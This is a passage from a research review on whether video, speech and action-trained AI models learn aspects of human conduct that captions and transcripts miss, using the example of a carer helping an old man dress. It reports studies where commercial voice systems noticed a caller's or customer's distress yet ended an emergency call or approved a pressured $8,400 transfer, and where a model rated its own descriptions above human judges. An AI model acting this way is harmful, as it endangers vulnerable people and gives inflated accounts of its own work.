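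Garcia and Isik also trained a version of V-JEPA 2.1 on artificial choices. They used MPNet's distances between captions to pick the odd one out of each triplet, otherwise using the same method. This control scored 0.123, compared with 0.165 for the version trained on people's choices, so people's choices must have supplied something that caption similarity did not. However, the control was bound to have difficulty exceeding 0.134, MPNet's own score, because it was trained to imitate MPNet.

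The lead over captions is less certain than the improvement over the untrained model. When the researchers resampled the test pairs, the gain from training V-JEPA 2.1 was clearly above zero (95% interval 0.065 to 0.173). But the interval for the trained model's score was 0.109 to 0.216, which includes the captions' score of 0.134. A simpler measure is how often a model picks the same odd one out as the participant, which would be 33% by guessing. On this measure, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 70.65% after training and MPNet scored 70.38%, a difference of one choice out of 368. TimeSformer had a larger lead, at 74.46%.

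### How close to the ceiling?

Garcia and Isik give a noise ceiling of 0.213, so V-JEPA 2.1's score of 0.165 appears to be more than three-quarters of the maximum possible. They calculated the ceiling by repeatedly splitting the participants' judgements in half, correlating the halves, correcting for the smaller samples and squaring the result. The ceiling therefore measures how well a second set of equally noisy judgements would predict the first.

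A model could exceed this ceiling, just as it could exceed self-agreement in Park and colleagues' interview study. The correlation behind the ceiling is 0.46 (the square root of 0.213). Under the usual assumptions about random error, a model that knew exactly how often people in general would pair any two clips could explain 46% of the variance in the test judgements. V-JEPA 2.1 explained a little over a third of that amount.

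The low consistency is also partly due to sparse data. Each choice involves three pairs of clips, so the 368 test choices provided 1,104 observations of 637 pairs, fewer than two per pair. If a hundred people had judged each triplet, the averages of their choices would have been much steadier, and the researchers could have seen more clearly how much the models still missed.

### What the films added to the captions

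To test whether a video model contains information that the captions lack, the researchers predicted participants' judgements from the captions alone and then from the captions and the video model together. The increase in explained variance is the video model's unique contribution. For V-JEPA 2.1, this rose from 0.02 before training to 0.04 afterwards, while the variance that the model and the captions both explained rose from 0.03 to 0.11. Most of the information the model gained was therefore already in the one-sentence captions.

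The 0.04 is the closest thing in the study to a measured surplus, but it is a surplus over these particular captions as embedded by MPNet, a small model for comparing sentences. The surplus over a good description may be smaller. The caption writers had to describe the people's actions and interactions in one sentence. Kamath and colleagues got much more information from caption writers by changing the instructions, and a stronger language model might extract more from the same sentences. Garcia and Isik therefore go too far in interpreting the 0.04 as structure that even an ideal caption embedding could not capture.

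Other tests suggest that training on the odd-one-out choices taught V-JEPA 2.1 something more general than how to sort these clips. The researchers trained simple predictors on its embeddings to estimate ratings that other people had given the clips. The embeddings from after the training gave better predictions of how positive an interaction was, how energetic it was and which person had more power, although the training had included none of these ratings. Predictions of whether the people were communicating got slightly worse. Captions are useful for predicting that, since they often contain words like "talking".

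In the most surprising test, a predictor classified animations of two shapes moving around a simple room with walls and objects as friendly, neutral or adversarial interactions. It was right 55% of the time using V-JEPA 2.1's original embeddings and 81% of the time using the embeddings after training on human choices. People agreed with each other about 83% of the time. The shapes have no faces or bodies, so the improvement can't come from recognizing smiles or hugs. Garcia and Isik call this zero-shot transfer, which means doing a new task without training on it. The video model hadn't been trained on the shapes, but they trained the predictor on 400 labelled animations. The test set had 100 animations, so the 81% figure has a wide margin of error (72% to 87%), but a gain this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

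### What a silent choice leaves out

The participants gave no reasons, but Garcia and Isik had given them written instructions to "focus on what the people are doing". In three hypothetical films, the old man's fingers slip on a button. The first carer waits and looks out of the window to spare him embarrassment, the second waits because she is reading her phone, and the third gently does up the button. Someone who attends to what the carers are doing may pick the third film as the odd one out, since the other two carers are both waiting. Someone told to attend to how the carers treat the man would probably pick the second. The wording of the instructions therefore determines which judgement the choices record, much as a coding scheme determines what annotators see.

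Someone also has to choose the films, and viewers can only pick out differences that the films contain. If every carer in the collection is patient, viewers never get to choose between patience and impatience.

Averaging also loses the differences between viewers. Suppose half of the viewers group the carer at the window with the one reading her phone, because neither helps, and the other half group her with the one who does up the button, because both are thinking of the man. The averages would place her midway between the other two, where no viewer would put her. Garcia and Isik acknowledge that their data average out individual differences, and suggest training models for particular people or groups. They also note that all 245 participants, whose average age was 19.5, came through one American university's research platform. Judgements of social similarity vary between cultures, and a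 viewer who has needed help with dressing might sort the three films differently.

A larger problem is that odd-one-out choices show which things people find similar, but not which they approve of. A model could learn to group respectful visits together and neglectful ones together without learning which group is better. If everyone's opinion of the two reversed but they still saw the same resemblances, their choices would stay the same, and so would the trained model. The choices can help a model distinguish kinds of conduct, including kinds that captions describe poorly, but a developer who wants it to prefer one kind has to get that preference from another source.

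One option is to ask viewers which of two filmed carers they would want for their own father. Their answers would show which carer they prefer without requiring them to give reasons, as in the backflip comparisons. But the problem with the robot hand would return, because a viewer may prefer a carer who only looks attentive on film.

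## Whether speech models trained on audio still work through text

A developer could also train a model directly on recordings, without asking anyone to describe or compare them. Speech offers the best test of whether this avoids codification, because researchers can compare the answers of a model given the audio with those of a model given only the transcript. Most of these tests concern topics, emotions, sarcasm or speaking style, which are stand-ins for values. But they deal with remarks like the old man's "No, I'm all right", where only the delivery showed that he wanted help.

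### How a speech model differs from a cascade

A cascade loses the man's hesitation when it transcribes "No, I'm all right". The usual speech model instead takes in the sound directly and has three parts. An audio encoder turns the recording into a long series of vectors, lists of numbers that describe successive moments of sound. A projector converts these vectors into the format in which the language model receives words. In Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, it turns lists of 1,280 numbers into lists of 4,096. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with a written question and produces an answer.

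Speech models don't produce a written transcript first, so the man's hesitation can in principle reach the language model. But developers usually train the parts separately before combining them, so the training is not strictly end-to-end. Many encoders come from Whisper, a speech recognizer trained to produce transcripts, and the language model learned from written text. A speech model might therefore transcribe internally and answer from that transcript, much as a cascade does.

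### Comparing speech models with matched cascades

Billa, who devised the surplus formula, tested whether four speech models still work through text. Billa compared each of the three open models with a matched cascade, which combined Whisper with the language model the speech model was built on. Ultravox, for example, contains Llama 3.1, so its matched cascade was Whisper followed by Llama 3.1. An unmatched cascade might contain a different language model that reasons differently about the same words, which would make the comparison misleading.

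Ultravox and its cascade behaved almost identically when sorting news items into four topics. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.93. If the four topics were equally common, that would mean they gave the same answer about 95% of the time. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For example, both filed "iTunes selling Band Aid song" under business instead of science and technology. In 81% of these shared mistakes, the transcription was correct, so the error came from the language model's reasoning.

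This is weaker evidence of internal transcription than it seems. The topic of a news item depends on its words, so even a model that interpreted tone very well would give the same answers. The items were also read by synthetic voices, which left little tone to interpret. Only two of Billa's six tasks used natural speech: recognizing emotion in lines from the television series *Friends*, and recognizing sarcasm in television clips. On these, Ultravox's kappa with its matched cascade fell to 0.52 and 0.55, as expected if it were using tone. But the accuracy table shows no benefit from tone. The cascade in that table combines Whisper with Qwen2.5-7B, so it isn't matched to any of the speech models.

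| System | News topics | Factual questions | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 85.0% | 38.8% | 51.8% | 60.0% |
| Ultravox | 83.3% | 37.5% | 39.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 80.5% | 8.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 81.5% | 14.9% | 30.2% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.6% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 68.1% |

None of the three open models beat this cascade on emotion, and only Phi-4-Multimodal beat it on sarcasm, by one percentage point, or about seven of the 690 clips. The open models may still have gained something from the audio, since the cascade contains a different language model, but any gain was too small to make up for their other weaknesses.

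Qwen2-Audio diverged most clearly from its matched cascade. Its agreement with the cascade (kappa) was between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks where the words suffice, but only 0.05 on sarcasm. But it was right about sarcasm only 52.8% of the time, barely better than guessing, so a speech model can differ from a cascade without being any better at recognizing tone.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model from Google, outscored the cascade by eight points on sarcasm. Tone may have helped, but Billa had no access to Gemini's language model, so couldn't build a matched cascade with it. Gemini also led by almost ten points on factual questions, where tone is irrelevant, so a better language model could explain both leads. On emotion, where tone should also help, Gemini and the cascade were level.

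### Erasing the text inside a speech model

Billa also looked for text inside the models. One method converts a model's internal states into the words they most resemble. In Ultravox's last layer, 34% of the resulting words and word fragments appeared in the true transcript. Billa gave this rough text to a separate copy of Llama 3.1, which agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly on news topics (kappa 0.94) but hardly at all on whether a film review was positive (0.14). A few recognizable words are enough to identify a topic, but a missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. The test therefore supports the idea that Ultravox transcribes speech internally when identifying topics, but doesn't show that readable internal text determines its other answers.

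To test causation, Billa used a method that finds and deletes the directions in a model's internal states that best predict some property. The "text" row of the table shows Ultravox's results after Billa deleted 159 directions that predicted the first word of each utterance.

| What Billa deleted | News topics | Positive or negative review | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 86.1% | 40.8% |
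| Text (159 directions) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random (159 directions) | 78.9% | 84.6% | 18.9% |
| Pitch and energy (2 directions) | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.7% |

Billa concludes that the models need their text representations to do these tasks, but the scores of zero are suspicious. A model that had lost all information about a review would still be right about half the time if it guessed "positive" or "negative". To be wrong every time, it would have to identify the right answer and avoid it or, much more likely, fail to give a usable answer. Billa's procedure altered nine layers at every step, including while the model was writing its answer, so it may have destroyed the model's ability to write "positive" as well as its ability to process the speech. A better test would alter only the states that correspond to the recording, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two permitted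 answers.

Deleting random directions barely affected accuracy on the reviews, so the number of deletions alone doesn't explain the collapse. But the same random deletions cut accuracy on emotion by more than half, and Billa warns that the emotion results should be treated with caution. Deleting pitch and energy lowered accuracy on emotion by only 3.1 points. This suggests that Ultravox makes little use of them, though it may still have used other parts of the delivery, such as pauses or voice quality, which the deletion did not target.

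### Encoding a tone and using it

*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) traced speaking style from the recording to the model's answer, using recordings of four speakers reading the same sentences in seven styles. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the style from the numbers in each layer of a model, and tested each probe on a speaker left out of its training. In the later layers of the audio encoders, the probes were right 82 to 85% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The researchers then asked three complete models to describe the tone in words.

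| Style | Qwen2-Audio | Chroma | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whispering | 1.2% | 14.8% | 93.9% |
| Laughing | 17.4% | 51.2% | 85.1% |
| Sad | 3.8% | 1.7% | 30.4% |
| Confused | 1.0% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| All seven styles | 19.7% | 22.6% | 53.7% |

The gap between 82% and these scores comes partly from how they were measured. The probes were trained on labelled examples of the seven styles, while the models answered in their own words, which a keyword list then sorted into categories. If a model described a laughing clip as "cheerful, laughing", the list would classify the answer as happy, and it would be marked wrong. Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes described sad speech as "sleepy", which was scored as an error even though it reasonably describes a slow, quiet voice.

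Qwen2-Audio's failures went well beyond vocabulary, because its answers mostly followed the words spoken. It described "Go to hell!" as angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles. It named the same tone in every style for 31% of sentences, compared with 0.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Some of this may again come from the scoring, since the prompt also asked what the person was saying. A model that repeated the sentence "Happy reading!" could have matched the keyword "happy" whatever tone it named. But that can't explain why Qwen2-Audio identified only about 1% of whispers.

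Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since Qwen2.5-Omni also learned to produce speech, which would favor retaining information about how things sound. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the two models have similar encoders but different projectors and language models, and Qwen2.5-Omni is newer. Chroma also learned to produce speech, by imitating voices, yet did little better than Qwen2-Audio. Testing the explanation would require training two copies of one model on the same recordings, with only one learning to speak.

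The probes also give a reason to doubt that Qwen2.5-Omni did better because it preserved more of the style. In its language model, probe accuracy fell from 81% in the first layer to 74% in the last, while in Qwen2-Audio's it stayed between 78% and 80%. Qwen2-Audio therefore kept more of the style but used less of it. A probe shows that researchers can extract information from a model's internal states, but it doesn't show that the model's answers depend on that information.

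Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested this difference directly with four open models. They used recordings of speakers saying the same or nearly the same words with different intonations or emotions. They asked each model to identify the tone from a transcript, from the audio, and from a transcript with a written note stating the tone. They then compared the gain in score from the audio with the gain from the note, both measured against the bare transcript.

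In one experiment, actors spoke fixed sentences in one of four emotions. Qwen2.5-Omni's internal states carried about 1.56 of a possible 2 bits of information about the emotion, almost none of which would be in a transcript. Yet the audio improved the model's score by only 48% as much as a written note stating the emotion did. When the task was to tell questions from statements by intonation, the audio gave three of the four models 30 to 36% of the improvement they got from a note. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, answered "statement" every time unless the note said otherwise.

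In seven of the eleven combinations of model and task, the model encoded the tone but underused it. This pattern isn't inevitable, since Audio Flamingo 3 went 92% of the way on the actors' emotions. Phi-4-Multimodal failed differently, losing much of the emotional information before it reached the language model.

Peng and Nuchged then altered the internal states to see if the answers changed. Shifting Qwen2.5-Omni's states from the average for neutral speech towards the average for angry speech raised the share of angry clips it recognized from 37% to 100%, which shows that the states can influence the answer. But strong shifts also changed the answers for some clips without the target tone, so this was closer to pushing the model towards one answer than to making it interpret tone correctly.

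Adding a transcript can make a speech model worse at recognizing tone. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested models on recordings of actors saying neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", with different emotions. Qwen2.5-Omni identified the emotion 34.0% of the time from the audio alone and 19.8% when it also had the transcript. Three other models did slightly worse with the transcript, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 34.9% to 41.7%.

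Chen and colleagues conclude that such models rely more on the words in speech than on how it sounds. The models also did badly on laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds, scoring between 16% and 23% when always naming the most common emotion would have scored 33%. These sounds contain no words that could mislead the models, so at least some of the failures must have another cause. The models often answered "neutral", which might mean that they failed to detect the emotion or that they default to a safe answer.

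There is also evidence that audio helps. *GlobeAudio* (2026) tests models with questions about recordings in many languages. Qwen3-Omni-Flash, a newer relative of Qwen2.5-Omni, scored an average of 8.7 percentage points lower when given a transcript instead of the audio. A transcript omits background noise and differences between voices as well as tone, so the drop doesn't measure the use of tone alone, but this model clearly used information in the audio beyond the words.

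### Commercial voice systems in 2026

A model that can name a speaker's emotion may still respond to it badly. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial systems that hold live spoken conversations: GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni. In one scenario, the system played an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call, and the caller cried while insisting that everything was fine. All four systems ended the call in all five runs. In another, a frightened customer authorized an $8,400 transfer, and the systems approved it in 19 of 20 runs.

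When the researchers asked directly whether the same speakers sounded distressed or frightened, three of the systems usually answered correctly. They could detect the distress but didn't act on it. This test is closer to the carer's situation than the emotion tests are, because it measures how a system treats someone whose voice contradicts their words.

Instructions helped in one scenario. When the researchers told the systems to attend to the customer's tone and not to approve the transfer on words alone if the customer sounded pressured, the systems escalated 15 of the 20 frightened calls. With a similar instruction in the dispatcher scenario, the systems mentioned the caller's distress more often, but the dispatcher stayed on the line in only one run of 20. A milder instruction to pay attention to how the customer sounded made GPT Realtime 2 escalate three of five frightened calls and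 three of five calm ones, which looks like general caution rather than sensitivity to fear.

The experiment was small. Each scenario had one scripted opening, which synthesized voices delivered in two ways, with five runs per condition. Five human listeners confirmed that the emotions were audible, but the researchers decided which response was correct, and no dispatchers or bank staff handled the same calls for comparison.

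A separate test gives a reason not to use such systems to describe recordings for training data. In the test, synthetic voices with various accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. When an Australian voice read about Italy, GPT Realtime 2 called the accent Italian and cited vocal features that weren't in the recording. A developer who asked it to describe carers' tone of voice might get descriptions that seem to be based on the sound but are based on the words.

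### Learning to converse without text

A model that never receives text cannot work through it. Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling*, trained such a model, dGSLM, on 2,000 hours of telephone conversations with each speaker on a separate channel. An encoder assigned every 20 milliseconds of sound to one of 500 types that it had learned from the recordings. A second model then learned to predict how the sequence of types would continue on both channels at once, so it could produce two people talking over each other.

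The researchers played dGSLM the beginnings of real conversations and had it continue them. They compared its continuations with those of a cascade trained on transcripts of the same calls and with what the callers actually said. Human raters scored naturalness and meaningfulness from 1 to 5.

| Measure | dGSLM | Cascade | Real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps per minute | 10.9 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
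| Laughs per minute | 3.6 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Naturalness | 3.70 | 2.38 | 4.23 |
| Meaningfulness | 2.48 | 2.70 | 4.21 |

dGSLM laughed about as often as the callers, though it interrupted more. It also learned that people tend to pause for longer within their own turns than between one speaker's turn and the next. Nobody had labelled laughter or pauses, so this is good evidence that a model can learn conversational timing without codification by people.

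The cascade's zeros come partly from how the researchers prepared its text. They removed any turn that fell entirely within the other speaker's turn, which would have included every "mm-hm" spoken while the other person kept talking. A more detailed transcript could have kept those. A textless model can also lose part of the record, as dGSLM's sound types did not explicitly encode intonation.

However, its speech made little sense. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the very short sound units and the small amount of training data. The calls contained about 12 million words, while text-based dialogue systems learned from tens of billions. More recordings would help, but training on them would take a lot of computing power. In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) estimated that the linguistic ability of speech-only models improves with computing power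 up to a thousand times more slowly than that of text models. They extrapolated from the methods of the time, and better ways of dividing up sound could change the estimate.

*Why Do Speech Language Models Fail to Generate Semantically Coherent Outputs?* (2024) examines three possible reasons: speech units represent sounds more than meanings, speech sequences are much longer than text, and the same word sounds different each time someone says it. The variation in sound interfered most with learning words. So the differences in tone and pace that make recordings attractive as evidence of values also make it harder for a model to learn what people are saying.

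### Why developers put the text back

Developers responded by combining speech with text. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) presented *Moshi*, a full-duplex system, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Moshi starts from a language model trained on text and processes three streams in parallel: the user's audio, its own audio, and a written version of its own words, which the developers call the inner monologue. At each 80-millisecond step, it predicts the text before the matching sound. Kyutai (2024), the laboratory that built Moshi, says this drastically improves the quality of the generated speech.

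Unlike a cascade, Moshi has no transcript of what the user says. If Moshi were listening to the old man, the carer's eight-second pause would last 100 steps, and nothing in the design would remove it. The text mainly guides what Moshi says, but it also affects when Moshi speaks. Most of the text stream is padding, because a word takes up far fewer text units than steps of sound. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) notes that inserting an end-of-padding marker can force Moshi to respond.

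Later systems have kept text in some form. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes several arrangements, including models that write a whole reply before speaking it and models that produce text and speech on separate channels. *TurnGuide* (2025) uses the same telephone calls that dGSLM was trained on, but adds text to guide each turn and make the speech more meaningful. *RetroThinker* (2026) aims to let speech models think back over a conversation. It builds on Moshi, which has a text stream and was initially trained on text.

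Full-duplex models could learn from recordings of home visits how long carers usually wait before they speak. They would learn from hurried carers as readily as from patient ones, because training rewards accurate prediction of the conversation whether or not the carer behaved well.

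## What models learn from raw video and recorded action

A developer can train a video model on film of the carer's visit without anyone captioning or labelling the film or comparing it with another. The model can learn to fill in parts of the film that a program has hidden, or to predict and copy what the filmed person does next. Researchers have tested such training mainly on physics, manual skill and the recognition of social situations. Apart from one test of social norms, these tests use stand-ins for values.

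### Predicting the hidden parts of a clip

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video, plus a million still images. A program cuts a short clip into blocks, each covering two frames and a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and removes some of them. An encoder turns the remaining blocks into embeddings. A second network, the predictor, takes these embeddings and the positions of the gaps, and predicts the embeddings of the missing blocks. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the correct answers, or targets. For each hidden block:

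loss = average of |predicted number − target number|

If the target is (0.8, −0.2) and the prediction is (0.5, 0.1), both numbers are off by 0.3, so the loss is 0.3. Real embeddings are longer, with 1,408 numbers in the largest version. Training changes the encoder and predictor to reduce the loss. If it also adjusted the targets to reduce the loss, the encoder could reach zero loss by producing the same numbers for every clip. To prevent this, the copy of the encoder that produces the targets changes only slowly, as a running average of the encoder's weights. The model neither receives nor produces text.

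Predicting embeddings instead of pixels lets the model ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. But the length of a carer's pause is also hard to predict, so training might discard some of the surplus too. Clip length is a more definite limit. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) describes the original V-JEPA, which used clips of about two seconds. V-JEPA 2 used 16-frame clips, which last four seconds, for the first 240,000 of its 252,000 training steps, then moved to 64-frame clips, which last 16 seconds. The carer's eight-second pause would therefore fit into a clip only during the last 5% of training.

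Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, changed the loss to include visible blocks as well as hidden ones, which encourages the encoder to represent where and when things happen. Together with other changes, this raised a robot's success at grasping by 20 percentage points. But specializing such a model in home visits would carry a risk. *Human-JEPA* (2026) reports that continued training can silently destroy a model's perception of fine detail as the targets drift, and that anchoring the targets to the original model prevents this.

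### Imitating recorded actions

Imitation needs a record of what the person did, which most films lack. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI solved this problem for the game Minecraft, where online videos show the screen but not the keys the player pressed. They paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software logged every key and mouse movement. One model learned from these logs to infer each action from the frames before and after it, then added the missing actions to about 70,000 hours of online video. A second model received only the earlier frames and learned to predict the next action. Its loss was 2 bits (−log₂ 0.25) if it gave a 25% chance to the key the player pressed, and 1 bit if it gave a 50% chance.

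This training used no text and taught the model to chop down trees and make a crafting table. After further training with rewards for collecting items, it made a diamond pickaxe, which requires a long chain of steps, in 2.5% of ten-minute games.

The team's treatment of waiting matters more for the carer. Players did nothing in about 35% of the recorded steps, perhaps because they were waiting for something in the game to finish. Early versions of the model did nothing far more often, sometimes more than 95% of the time, so Baker and colleagues removed those steps from the training data. That was sensible for Minecraft, but the same filter would delete the eight seconds of the dressing routine in which the carer keeps her hands in her lap.

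Robot developers now use films from head-mounted cameras in a similar way. In *EgoVLA* (2025), the model receives the camera's view, the current position of the wearer's hands and a written instruction, and predicts how the wrists and fingers will move. Software then converts these movements into commands for a robot. *EgoScale* (2026) extended this approach to more than 20,000 hours of human video and found that prediction error fell steadily as the hours increased. Both systems start from models that learned from text as well as images. They predict only hand movements, so a robot trained this way on recordings of the carer would not learn to look out of the window.

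Assran and colleagues instead kept V-JEPA 2's encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of robot arm video, with a log of the arm's position and grip. The predictor takes the current frame and a proposed movement, and predicts the embedding of the next frame. The robot receives a photograph of the goal, tries many movements in the predictor, and carries out the one whose predicted embedding is closest to the photograph's. The table compares this system with Octo, a robot model that the team fine-tuned by imitation on the full set of recordings from which the 62 hours came. Each figure is an average across two laboratories, with ten trials in each.

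| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Neither laboratory appeared in the training data, and the planning model's training recordings weren't labeled as successes or failures. The model could learn from failures too, since a dropped cup also shows what a movement leads to. But the result depended on help from the team, who manually tried several camera positions until one worked and supplied two intermediate photographs for the pick-and-place tasks.

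The photograph also has to define success. A picture of the old man with his shirt buttoned would be an equally good goal for the carer who waits and for a colleague who does up every button for him.

### Physical regularities

Developmental psychologists test infants by showing them an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and vanishes, to see if they look longer at it than at a possible one. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to V-JEPA. The model predicted the embeddings of upcoming frames in two nearly identical videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one. The researchers counted it as correct if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

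V-JEPA scored 98%, 66% and 62% on three sets of such videos. Untrained copies of the network scored close to chance, so its structure alone does not explain the results. A model that predicted pixels and two models that answer in text, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than the untrained networks. No one had given V-JEPA a caption about objects continuing to exist, a fact so obvious that people seldom write it down. These results are good evidence that training on video can avoid reporting bias.

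The results varied by property, though. A version trained on tutorial videos detected unsupported objects 98% of the time, but it did not clearly beat untrained networks on collisions or on objects passing through each other. The researchers chose the amount of preceding video that gave each model its best score on each property, so the figures are best cases.

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) evaluates four video models on IntPhys 2, a harder test that uses more realistic scenes with moving cameras and changing shadows.

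| Model or group | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours | 52% |
| V-JEPA trained on tutorials | 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA trained on children's head-camera footage | 472 hours | 50% |
| VideoMAE trained on children's head-camera footage | 472 hours | 53% |
| People | – | 96% |

Garrido and colleagues, who trained the tutorial model, had found that 128 hours of video was enough for it to score above 70% on every property in an easier test. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 13,000 times as much video and did no better on IntPhys 2.

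A model can also score well for the wrong reason. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each impossible event becomes visible, then counted only the prediction error in that part of the video. On one test of whether objects move continuously, this lowered the score of a model trained on children's head-camera footage from about 80% to 54%. Much of its apparent success had come from errors elsewhere in the picture. The same correction raised a larger V-JEPA model's score from about 68% to 73%. A model that separated films of respectful and neglectful carers would need a similar check, because it might be responding to irrelevant details such as the furniture.

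### Tests of social understanding

*Modeling dynamic social vision* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 image, video and language models on short clips of two people. It used each model's embeddings to predict how people had rated the clips. Many vision models predicted ratings of the physical scene about as well as the noise ceiling allows, but predicted ratings of actions and social interactions poorly. Language models given only one-sentence captions predicted those ratings better. But they poorly predicted activity in brain areas associated with watching people interact, so the captions did not capture everything that viewers respond to.

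Garcia and Isik later used the same clips for their odd-one-out experiment. Before any training on people's choices, V-JEPA 2 picked the same clip as the participant 63.9% of the time, well above chance but below the best caption embeddings. It had therefore learned a good deal from video alone about which scenes people group together, although similar settings or movements could explain part of the agreement.

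*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to values. It contains 1,853 videos from head-mounted cameras, with questions about what the wearer should do next and why. The norms cover areas such as safety, privacy and politeness. In the first version of the study, people scored 92% and the best model scored 45%. The models were vision-language models, so they had already been trained partly on text.

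The same is true of the models in *SOCIAL CAPTION* (Mathur, Thumu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested them on 943 multiple-choice questions, such as why an audience is laughing, about 145 one-minute videos. Guessing among the four possible answers would score 25%, and people without special training score about 85%. Most of the open models could not process sound, so every model received one frame per second, with or without a transcript.

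| Model | Frames only | Transcript only | Frames and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B (text model) | – | 64.6% | – |
| LongVA | 53.0% | – | 65.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 65.3% | – | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | – | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | – | 82.1% |

Qwen2-VL and LongVA both contain a version of the text model in the first row. Adding frames to the transcript raised the score by 7.4 percentage points with Qwen2-VL, but with LongVA the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The frames evidently hold information that the transcript lacks, and whether a model benefits depends on how it processes them. Models also score fairly well with only a transcript, perhaps because the questions and answers themselves give clues.

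Gemini 2.5 Pro came within three points of people, and newer systems may have closed the gap since its release in 2025. But choosing the right answer is easier than noticing what matters without a prompt. Mathur and colleagues also asked models to describe the interactions, and people scored the descriptions out of 30. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 68.4% of the questions correctly, but its descriptions scored only 14.8, compared with 23.2 for Qwen2.5-VL, which uses the same language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions scored 26.1 when people judged them and 29.96 when the model judged them itself, which is a reason not to leave such scoring to models.

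### Where text enters "raw" training

Text can affect a model that is never trained on text, because people often use words to choose the videos it learns from. About a third of V-JEPA 2's training samples came from HowTo100M, a collection of tutorial videos. Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) built the collection by searching YouTube for the names of tasks on the website WikiHow. They wanted visible tasks such as pruning a tree, so they excluded abstract ones such as ending a toxic relationship, along with WikiHow's whole category on relationships.

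Words also influenced the choice of the rest of V-JEPA 2's training video. Assran and colleagues took a large collection of YouTube videos and kept scenes that resembled clips in four datasets with labelled actions. One of these, Kinetics, sorts clips into classes such as kayaking and ironing. For another, Something-Something, workers received short phrases such as "throwing something" and filmed themselves acting them out, so the description came before the event. This selection raised the model's average score on recognition tests by 1.4 points. A scene in which a carer refrains from acting would probably be less likely to be kept than one in which she irons a shirt.

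"Language-free" image training also depends on language. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan, Tong and colleagues trained models on web images without their captions. But the images came from MetaCLIP, whose developers had selected images with captions that matched a list of about 500,000 words and phrases. The Minecraft team also used search terms to find its videos, and used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to help filter the frames.

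At other points, the model itself receives the text:

- Captions: *VL-JEPA* (2025) describes a model in the same family that trained first on a massive collection of captions, then on 25 million questions and answers about images and videos.
- A language-model backbone: Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model so that it could answer questions about video.
- Instructions: *JEPA-WAM* (2026) describes a robot system that turns each written instruction into generated pictures, which V-JEPA 2.1 then encodes. The robot model receives an image, but the instruction determined what the image shows.
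- Test questions: a question about why the audience is laughing tells the model that the laughter matters. To test whether V-JEPA 2 could anticipate what a cook would do next, Assran and colleagues trained a classifier to choose from a fixed list of verbs and nouns.

These uses of text have different effects. Selecting films by keyword leaves the surplus in each film intact but skews the collection towards things people name. Using captions as training targets carries their reporting bias into the weights. Test questions needn't change the weights, but they determine which abilities researchers discover and try to improve.

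### What no camera records

Even a model trained without any text would learn only from what the camera recorded. The film shows the carer turning to the window, but she could be doing so out of tact or boredom. If the man snapped at her last week for helping too soon, she is pausing because of something the film doesn't show.

What the carer refrains from doing is a partial exception. If most carers in the training films step in after three seconds, a model that predicts what comes next will make a larger error when she waits for eight. The error shows that something expected did not happen, but not why. This works only for omissions that are unusual in the collection. If no carer ever shouts, one more visit without shouting produces no error, and the model can predict this without learning whether the carers all share a value against shouting or it never occurred to any of them to shout.

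The recording leaves out some of the people with a stake in the visit. Another client may be waiting because the carer let this man take his time, and a viewer who could see both homes might judge her patience differently. Families who refuse a camera in the bedroom are also missing from the data, and they may be the ones who care most about privacy. A head-mounted camera also doesn't record the wearer's face.

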